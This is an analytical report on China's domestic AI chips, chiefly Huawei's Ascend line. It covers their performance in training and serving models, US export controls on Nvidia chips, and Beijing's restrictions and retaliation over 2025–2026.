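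The comparison is between different models as well as different chips. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, said M4 was 55 times as efficient as two months earlier, after a redesign that left only about 0.2 per cent of the data in the calculations and moved some of the work to solid-state drives. Much of that gain would presumably carry over to Nvidia's chips. Software also affects speed. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another.

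### Training models

The evidence for training on Chinese chips is newer and less complete:

| Model | What happened on Chinese chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | Training failed on Ascend, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia | Second-hand accounts |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | Full training and service | Meituan's statements, which don't name the chip |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, July 2026 | Further training by an outside institute on the Ascend 910C | A technical paper with measurements |
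| ByteDance Seed-OSS series | Pre-training, the first and longest stage | ByteDance's confirmation, reported by state media |
| China Telecom Xing4.1-Preview, December 2026 | Full training on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Media reports, and a three-day livestream of a training system with over 8,000 Ascend cards |

According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train R2, but they couldn't complete a single training run.

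LongCat-2.0 is the most ambitious of the successes. Meituan, best known for food delivery, wrote in its description of *LongCat-2.0* that it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", over millions of accelerator-days and more than 35 trillion tokens, without returning to an earlier saved copy. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reported that Meituan said it used 50,000 chips, all domestic. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that Meituan didn't name the manufacturer. Huawei uses the term "superpod", so the chips may well be its Ascend chips.

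A rough calculation suggests that the claim is plausible but that the chips ran well below the full speed of an Ascend 910C. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵, operations. If "millions" means two million accelerator-days, 50,000 chips would have taken 40 days and averaged 58 trillion operations a second each, about 7 per cent of the 910C's rated 16-bit speed. The chips may have been weaker than the 910C or used inefficiently, or Meituan may have included trial runs in its total.

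The resulting model was good but not the best. Meituan reports that it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 69.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, has the most useful measurements. The team gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, further training on a CloudMatrix 384. With published open-source settings, the chips did useful work at only 11.67 per cent of their rated speed. Communication took 52 per cent of the recorded processing time, even on Huawei's fast network. After the team divided the work differently and rewrote many of the programs that run on the chips, useful work rose to 34.22 per cent of the rated speed.

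If the 910C's rated speed is four-fifths of an H100's, that share comes to about 270 trillion operations a second after tuning, up from about 90 before. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion per H100 and 1,233 trillion per GB300 for an earlier DeepSeek model. The models and settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a well-tuned 910C does about three-quarters of an H100's work in training, and an untuned one about a quarter.

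### Leaving Nvidia's software

Most AI developers write for CUDA, the software platform Nvidia has built around its chips since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. A developer who switches has to replace or retune the kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Standard kernels already run well on Ascend. In the Shenzhen tests, matrix multiplication kept the relevant circuits more than 90 per cent busy. Newer operations ran less efficiently. DeepSeek-V4's method of selecting which earlier text to consult took about a quarter of the computing time, because the chips spent most of that quarter fetching scattered data while their arithmetic units sat idle.

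Earlier Ascend chips also needed a different programming style from Nvidia's, because they applied one instruction to a whole block of data at once. Epoch AI notes that the 950 adds hardware for CUDA's style, in which many small threads run side by side. This should make it easier to move programs from Nvidia chips to Ascend, although the added hardware takes up some of the area of a smaller chip.

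Experts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Their article followed DeepSeek's 30 September release of Ascend versions of six of its programming tools.

The Shenzhen results partly support both views. The software was good enough to train a very large model, but most of the speed came from specialists' work on that particular model. DeepSeek has engineers who can do this, but smaller companies may not. For running models, Huawei has made switching to its chips easier with a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source program.

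DeepSeek seems willing to commit to Huawei's chips. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. If each chip drew roughly 1.5 kilowatts, as in the CloudMatrix, a gigawatt would power nearly 700,000 of them, more than twice as many as Epoch AI estimates for 2026. Huawei hasn't yet made enough chips for such a cluster, and good software can't make up for the shortfall.

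### Nvidia chips inside China and abroad

Chinese companies still have Nvidia chips they legally bought, such as the H800, which DeepSeek used, and the H20. They don't disclose how many still work. Epoch AI judges that Chinese AI laboratories increasingly use domestic chips but "still reach for Nvidia hardware when they can get it".

Some Chinese AI companies have apparently got banned chips too. Most of the public evidence concerns Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model drew wide attention in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the company of buying servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026).

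In November Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Stan (2026) noted in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, useful for experiments or serving customers but far too few to train a model as large as Kimi K3 in a reasonable time. Kratsios's accusation implies more chips, though he gave no number.

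Renting chips abroad was easier, and for a long time it was legal. Hess (2026) reported in early November, in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe. It mainly wanted them to run its models but also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

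Moonshot also had a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, but dropped it after Washington announced its rule on rented computing, The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported. The B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for about $7.72 an hour at the end of October, so $150 million would have paid for about 2,200 of them for a year. On paper, Moonshot would need 10,000 to 15,000 Ascend 950DTs to replace them, or 3 to 5 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

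The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who said that the company usually takes six months between major releases but could take a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing. So Moonshot doesn't seem to expect Chinese chips to fill the gap quickly. The estimate assumes a complete loss of access, but the new rule requires licences for large-scale supply and may not affect smaller arrangements.

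The same report described delays at Z.AI, another Beijing company, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said the model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new restrictions on computing could delay it further, into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

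### Developers' complaints and official confidence

On 6 December Yan gave M4 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. He was speaking at a MiniMax event where a Huawei engineer had come to explain how well the two companies' products worked together. The complaint was awkward for Huawei, and MiniMax's redesign to save computing power makes it more believable. Yan did have an incentive to complain, though, since a shortage excuses a model's weaknesses and may attract investment or government help.

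The sources on Moonshot are harder to assess. They were anonymous, and people close to the company might exaggerate the damage in the hope of softening the rule. But admitting to dependence on American chips is risky for a Chinese company, because it can attract investigators in Washington and disapproval in Beijing. Moonshot's conduct also supports their account, since it would have had little reason to pursue computing in Indonesia and Europe at considerable expense if it could get enough suitable chips at home.

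Chinese officials have said little in public about how well the chips perform, but they have put the chips on display. Huawei chose the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, which Xi opened, for the first public showing of its Atlas 950 system, according to Li's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (2026). Chi and Xu's article in the state-run Global Times quotes Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, as saying that recent examples show Chinese models training on Chinese chips at scale.

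State media have an obvious motive to praise domestic chips, both to encourage companies to buy them and to tell Washington that its controls are failing. Still, most of the examples in Chi and Xu's article are real achievements, and outsiders can check some of the technical details. In the same article, Lu Wei of the Internet Society of China described the goal as moving "beyond running demos to achieving continuous, reliable use", which suggests that the industry has not yet reached it.

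Of the successes described here, LongCat-2.0 and the Shenzhen experiment came before the summit, while DeepSeek's operating data, M4 and China Telecom's new model came more than two months after it. Officials preparing for Washington might have known about some of the later work in advance. They could also see that Chinese models were competing with American ones, and may have taken this as a sign that China could manage without more Nvidia chips. But if Kratsios was right about Kimi K3, one of the most impressive of those models owed its success partly to Nvidia chips. The overseas data centres were also still open to Chinese customers in September.

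## How Beijing responded when offered Nvidia chips

When Xi went to Washington in September 2026, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy Nvidia's H200, but only a small fraction of the chips had entered mainland China. The companies still lacked Beijing's permission, and Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips for more than a year.

### The H20 in 2025

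The H20, the weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, has a total processing performance of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower control band starts. Its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, the same as the Ascend 950DT's. It was therefore slow at training models but good at running them, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter ending in April 2025. That month Washington began to require licences for it, and Nvidia (2026) reported $4.5 billion in charges as a result. In July the Trump administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China.

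By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let someone track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia said it did not, and the regulator published no evidence. But the suspicion had some basis, because members of the US Congress had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly in government work, and asking why they needed it when Chinese alternatives existed.

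The Financial Times reported that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had also offended Chinese leaders. He had said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. China's pursuit of self-reliance is meant to prevent this kind of dependence.

H20 sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call on the website VectorShift. Nvidia attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China.

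In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another reduced Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. According to the Financial Times, regulators had asked Chinese chip designers how their products compared with the chips Nvidia could sell in China, and concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. This is the most direct evidence that officials thought domestic chips were good enough. But the regulators were comparing domestic chips with ones Nvidia had deliberately weakened, and were relying partly on companies that would gain from a ban.

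### How Beijing keeps chips out

China has no published law against buying Nvidia's chips. Officials use several less formal methods:

- They give companies guidance, often in meetings. Because it is unpublished, officials can vary it from company to company or drop it without announcing a change of policy.
- They summon suppliers and buyers. The H20 summons warned every Chinese customer that a purchase might later look like a security lapse.
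- They check shipments. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs teams at major ports were looking for the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, and had widened the search to smuggled chips that US rules prohibited. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents that the H200 could not enter.
- They set conditions on public money. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide individually on those further along.
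- Since the summer of 2026 they have approved imports case by case.

The data-centre rule has the clearest purpose, which is to guarantee Chinese chip designers the customers over whom the state has most influence. It applies to foreign AI chips in general, so Nvidia could not meet it by offering better products.

### Trump's offer of the H200

The H200, which Trump agreed to release in December 2025, scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the US measure of performance. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that, under the licence terms, Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it sells in the United States, an American laboratory must verify every shipment, and buyers must certify that they will not use the chips for military purposes.

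The US government collects its 25 per cent fee as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, on their way to China (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Chinese companies wanted the chips anyway. At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that they had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Chinese officials were more hesitant. According to Reuters, they discussed requiring companies to buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200. After the customs ban in January, they approved a first batch of several hundred thousand in principle, but those approvals did not lead to deliveries.

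In mid-May, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The Next Web reported that none of the chips had shipped, and that Trump told journalists on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed the H200. This fits the suggestion that the stalled sales came up, although Greer said export controls did not.

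US officials do not seem to have been the main obstacle by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security to approve the sales faster. On 14 July he told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had also received US approval to buy advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD.

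### What reached the mainland

Beijing relented a little in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The chips were for training models, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running models.

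The first substantial deliveries followed within weeks. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by 19 August, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported that each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 reported in May, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

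The amounts that Washington allowed and Beijing admitted were very different:

| 2026 | H200s | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| May | up to 750,000 | American clearances, at ten companies and 75,000 each |
| July | under 200,000 | Total that Beijing might approve |
| August | about 20,000 | Received by ByteDance and Tencent |
| November | about 10,000 each | Received by "several" large internet companies |
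| November | about 600,000 | Held in Hong Kong |

The last two figures come from a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, but mainland customs officials can still stop goods that arrive from there. Reuters described the chips as awaiting shipment to the mainland, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* said that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't power them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

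Nvidia's reported revenue doesn't fit well with such a large stockpile. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Nvidia might not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, or Reuters' sources might have overestimated the stock. The revenue fits better with deliveries of about 10,000 chips each to several companies, though it would also include some chips that never left Hong Kong.

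Nvidia had not expected these sales, having assumed in August that it would have no revenue from data-centre processors in China for that quarter. The $2.4 billion was only about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres worldwide.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Chinese import limits may explain the halt, because buyers with hundreds of thousands of chips stuck in Hong Kong have little use for more. Another possible reason is that members of Congress were pressing Trump to reverse the H200 approvals.

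That pressure had grown after the New York Times linked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to a businesswoman whom US intelligence officials suspected of passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unsubstantiated, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia scandal may test fragile US-China truce, experts say* (2026). Huang, who had lobbied for the licences, resigned shortly before Kress's announcement. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He could have meant either government, so the halt is poor evidence of what Beijing wanted.

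### Do officials think domestic chips suffice?

In July, officials admitted H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, which suggests they thought Chinese companies lacked enough good chips for that work. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping its focus on self-sufficiency.

Chinese companies are behaving as if they need more chips for running models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card weak enough to be sold in China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). At about $11,400 each, the orders are worth more than $35 billion. Officials could still believe that domestic chips suffice for running models. They had reached roughly that conclusion about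 the H20, and Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's on this work.

Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that the companies mainly want the cards for running models. The cards perform about as well as the RTX 6000D, which Chinese companies had avoided in 2025 because they thought it too expensive. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX 6000D, and its price in China has doubled. The official guidance of September 2025 probably also discouraged buyers, but the price increase suggests that computing power became scarcer.

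Chinese orders exaggerate demand. They total more than 6 million cards, but Nvidia expects to make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027 and has told partners they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for. Buyers therefore have good reason to order ten times what they need. Even so, 5 to 10 per cent of 6 million would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards.

H200 prices are less open to this objection. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the server, compared with about 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT card. The H200's hardware is better, but not by enough to explain a price three times as high. Buyers are probably also paying for Nvidia's software and for a chip they can get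 immediately.

Buyers may pay less than a seller quotes, and other prices were lower. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement notice from 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Still, the price of a server tripled in the year that Washington legalized H200 sales to China. Growing demand for AI explains part of the increase, but Beijing's import limits must have contributed.

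### Is Beijing accepting worse chips to build an industry?

This reading fits most of what Beijing did. Officials excluded foreign chips first from the data centres they fund, considered tying H200 purchases to domestic ones, and allowed H200s in mainly for the work that Chinese chips do worst. A government that wanted to help its chipmakers without seriously harming its AI companies might do much the same.

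If the stockpile is as large as Reuters' sources say, Beijing is keeping out 600,000 H200s, which would have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. This comparison counts each H200 as one H100, the unit Epoch AI uses, because the two have the same peak arithmetic speed. The H200s would also contain 3.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, China's scarcest chip component. That would be more than the country can produce, as CXMT was forecast to make 2 million this year.

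Huawei has already sold all the chips it can make, so it would probably lose few orders this year if H200s came in. Protecting its current sales therefore can't justify keeping H200s out, and the reasons must concern later years. An H200 bought now will run for several years and could replace a purchase from Huawei in 2028, when Chinese memory production should be much higher. Engineers who have enough Nvidia chips also have little reason to learn Huawei's software.

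Officials also have reason to distrust the supply of Nvidia chips. Washington reversed itself on the H20 within three months, and came under pressure in November 2026 to withdraw the H200. A company that builds its next model around H200s might be unable to buy more when it needs them. Officials could therefore prefer a worse chip from Shanghai to a better one from Taiwan that needs an American licence, even if they are quite pessimistic about Huawei.

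### Is Beijing holding out for better chips?

Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 in the summer of 2025, and by December Trump had approved the much better H200. Huang's lobbying and Trump's wish for good relations with Xi may explain the improved offer, but officials in Beijing could reasonably have concluded that refusing weak chips gets them better ones. If so, they might now be rejecting the H200 in the hope of getting the B300.

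There is little evidence that Beijing restricted Nvidia chips as a bargaining tactic. The September 2025 guidance and the data-centre rule would be useful as leverage, but the rule also excludes the B300. In July, China weakened its bargaining position by admitting some H200s, and it got nothing visible in return. Patel and colleagues reported that when Chinese negotiators asked for relief from export controls in 2025, they asked for memory, which would help Chinese chipmakers and not Nvidia.

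Beijing might also object to the terms of sale. The requirement that an American laboratory handle each chip on its way to China could alarm a regulator that already suspected backdoors, and the 25 per cent tariff probably raises the price. But the same terms apply to every chip, so they don't explain why officials would let in 10,000 for one company and stop the rest.

If Nvidia could offer the B300 and Beijing admitted it in large numbers, that would show Beijing had been holding out for a better chip, whereas rationing it like the H200 would show that Beijing was protecting its own industry. The RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia plans to begin shipping commercially in the first quarter of 2027, will provide an earlier but less decisive test. It would compete with Chinese chips at running models, work that officials wanted to reserve for domestic suppliers. If customs officers stop the cards,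 as they did the 6000D, it will be more likely that Beijing is protecting its industry. If they let the cards in, officials are probably more worried about the shortage of computing power than they were in 2025.

### Why companies and officials disagree

A company that chooses Ascend chips has to pay to rewrite its software and may release its next model late. Much of the benefit goes to later customers, because Huawei fixes the faults the company finds. In a made-up example, switching costs a company 100 million yuan and brings it 40 million in benefits, while ten other companies gain 15 million each. China gains a net 90 million, but the company loses 60 million, so it will buy from Nvidia unless somebody stops it.

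Officials also give more weight than AI companies do to a crisis, such as a conflict over Taiwan, that would cut every Chinese company off from American chips at once. A company competing to release a better model within six months can't plan mainly for that. Its orders for Nvidia chips are therefore good evidence of the quality and supply of Chinese chips, but not of what Beijing would concede to get more American ones.

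Officials relaxed the import limits in July after months of demand from companies, so a severe enough shortage can change policy. But they kept the concession small and tied it to training, which suggests they were willing to leave much of the shortage in place.

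## How Beijing responded when US controls tightened

If Chinese officials turned away the H200 because they no longer needed American technology, they might have protested against new US restrictions, but they wouldn't have run risks to get them removed. Beijing's reactions to three American measures since September 2025 offer a test of that explanation. One measure restricted subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, another would restrict chipmaking machines but is still before Congress, and the latest restricts chips in overseas data centres. The reactions ranged from worldwide controls on rare earths to a statement by an embassy spokesman.

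### Subsidiaries and rare earths, autumn 2025

A company on the US Entity List could often keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed firms. The rule combined listed firms' stakes, so it covered a company if two of them owned 25 per cent each. Huawei and SMIC both work through many subsidiaries, but the rule applied to every industry, not only chips.

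China's commerce ministry immediately condemned the rule and promised to respond. It later complained that Washington had introduced a series of restrictions within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid, and that the change to the list affected thousands of Chinese companies.

On 9 October the ministry announced its own export controls on five more rare-earth metals, the equipment and know-how for processing rare earths, and some battery materials. The most far-reaching part required a licence for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Rare-earth magnets have many uses, including in the motors that position wafers inside lithography machines, so the licence rule could have affected ASML and its customers.

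Much of the text copied American methods, including controls on goods made abroad. Under it, Beijing would generally have refused licences to companies at least half-owned by firms on China's own lists, and would have reviewed case by case any exports used to make logic chips of 14 nm or finer.

Trump replied the next day by threatening controls on critical software and an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. After he met Xi in Busan on 30 October, China suspended the October measures for a year. The United States dropped the tariff threat and halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. It also suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

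Beijing gave up few of the export controls it had been using. The licence requirement for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths was not due to start until December, and China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April 2025 for seven other rare earths.

Beijing seems to have cared about the Affiliates Rule, since its October controls risked a ruinous tariff and gave foreign manufacturers a reason to look for suppliers outside China. But it isn't clear how much of the reaction concerned chips. The rule affected companies in many other industries, and Beijing also wanted lower tariffs. The ministry is unlikely to have drafted such a detailed package in ten days, so it had probably prepared the controls earlier and may have been waiting for an occasion to use them.

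Beijing also got no relief from the older controls on AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines, even after using its best leverage. Either it didn't insist on relief or Washington refused.

### Machines and chips in the defence bill

In July 2026 reports emerged that senators would fold three export control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarised what they contained in early December:

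| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restricts Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and gives partner governments 150 days to align their own controls |

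The AI Overwatch Act would change less than its description suggests, because officials already refuse licences for Blackwell chips by default. It would mainly stop Trump from offering those chips to Xi, at least for 18 months.

The MATCH Act could do more damage to Chinese production, which relies on ASML's older machines and on regular servicing. An earlier version would have banned servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened it to let companies such as ASML service them with American permission. How much that helps SMIC depends on how often Washington grants permission.

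None of this was law in early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that the final text could appear within days.

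Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in it. But they could still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. That opposition may be weaker this time, since Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, told Jensen Huang at a hearing on 3 December that Huang now claimed to support the bill.

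Beijing's public response has been mild. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill and that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest. Chow (2026) called this a stark assessment in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, but the statement as quoted there contains no threat of retaliation.

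The mild response is weak evidence that Beijing doesn't care about chipmaking machines. Governments often wait for a bill to become law before they retaliate, and a Chinese threat might have helped the sponsors win votes. Beijing also had less to gain from bargaining with Trump over a bill than over a Commerce Department rule. He can suspend a rule, but Congress can override his veto, as it did after he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020. The embassy answered all three bills together, so its statement doesn't show whether the machines worried Beijing more than the finished chips.

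### The rule on overseas data centres

The rule on rented computing came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim was to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster explains how it works:

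1. Anyone supplying listed AI chips must consider who will use them. The rule applies when the supplier knows that the data centre will serve companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
2. The supplier needs a licence if those customers together get computing with a combined score above 12 million. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked buildings.
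3. The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that starts with other customers and later switches to Chinese ones needs a licence once it passes the threshold.
4. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

Under the threshold, a data centre could rent roughly 220 B300s to Chinese customers without a licence, since each chip scores about 54,000 (13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, multiplied by 4). The $150 million Indonesian deal that Moonshot dropped would have covered about ten times as many chips for a year.

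Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) also reports an exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies, of which Alibaba and ByteDance are among the biggest. Morrison Foerster calls it the "commercial recommender exception", which suggests that it covers systems for choosing which products or posts to show people, but not the training of large models. That would make the exemption smaller than the size of these companies implies.

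Beijing responded through two ministries on 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said China would take the necessary steps to protect its interests. The commerce ministry went further, promising countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

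Some of this language is standard. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the same ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition" in October, when Washington told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The explicit threat is more informative, because in June the ministry had responded to an American move to close loopholes in the chip controls by only urging Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). That move was probably the guidance on overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which restated an existing requirement. The November rule took away something Chinese companies were still legally using, so a sharper response makes sense.

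### The meeting in Shenzhen

The rule came out as Trump was leaving for China. Reuters noted that he often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi. The US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also negotiates the trade truce with Beijing. Chinese officials could therefore have seen the rule as something to bargain over.

Chinese leaders still gave Trump an unusually warm reception. Xi met him at Shenzhen airport on 18 November, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, and the two men talked the next afternoon, the day the rule took effect. According to China Money Network's summary of the Chinese account, they agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI and drug control. Xi said disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately should be "managed constructively".

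The meeting did not change the controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported no new agreement on rare earths or tariffs either.

The day after the meeting, Bessent said no further restrictions were needed on older Nvidia chips for China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). If he meant to reassure Beijing, the statement had little value, because Chinese officials were themselves keeping most of those chips out.

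As of 20 November, Beijing had threatened countermeasures but not taken them. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, so Beijing could retaliate just by letting the suspension lapse. It could also slow rare-earth shipments without announcing anything. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* reported that US officials were already complaining in September that deliveries were falling short. The shortfall may have had nothing to do with chips.

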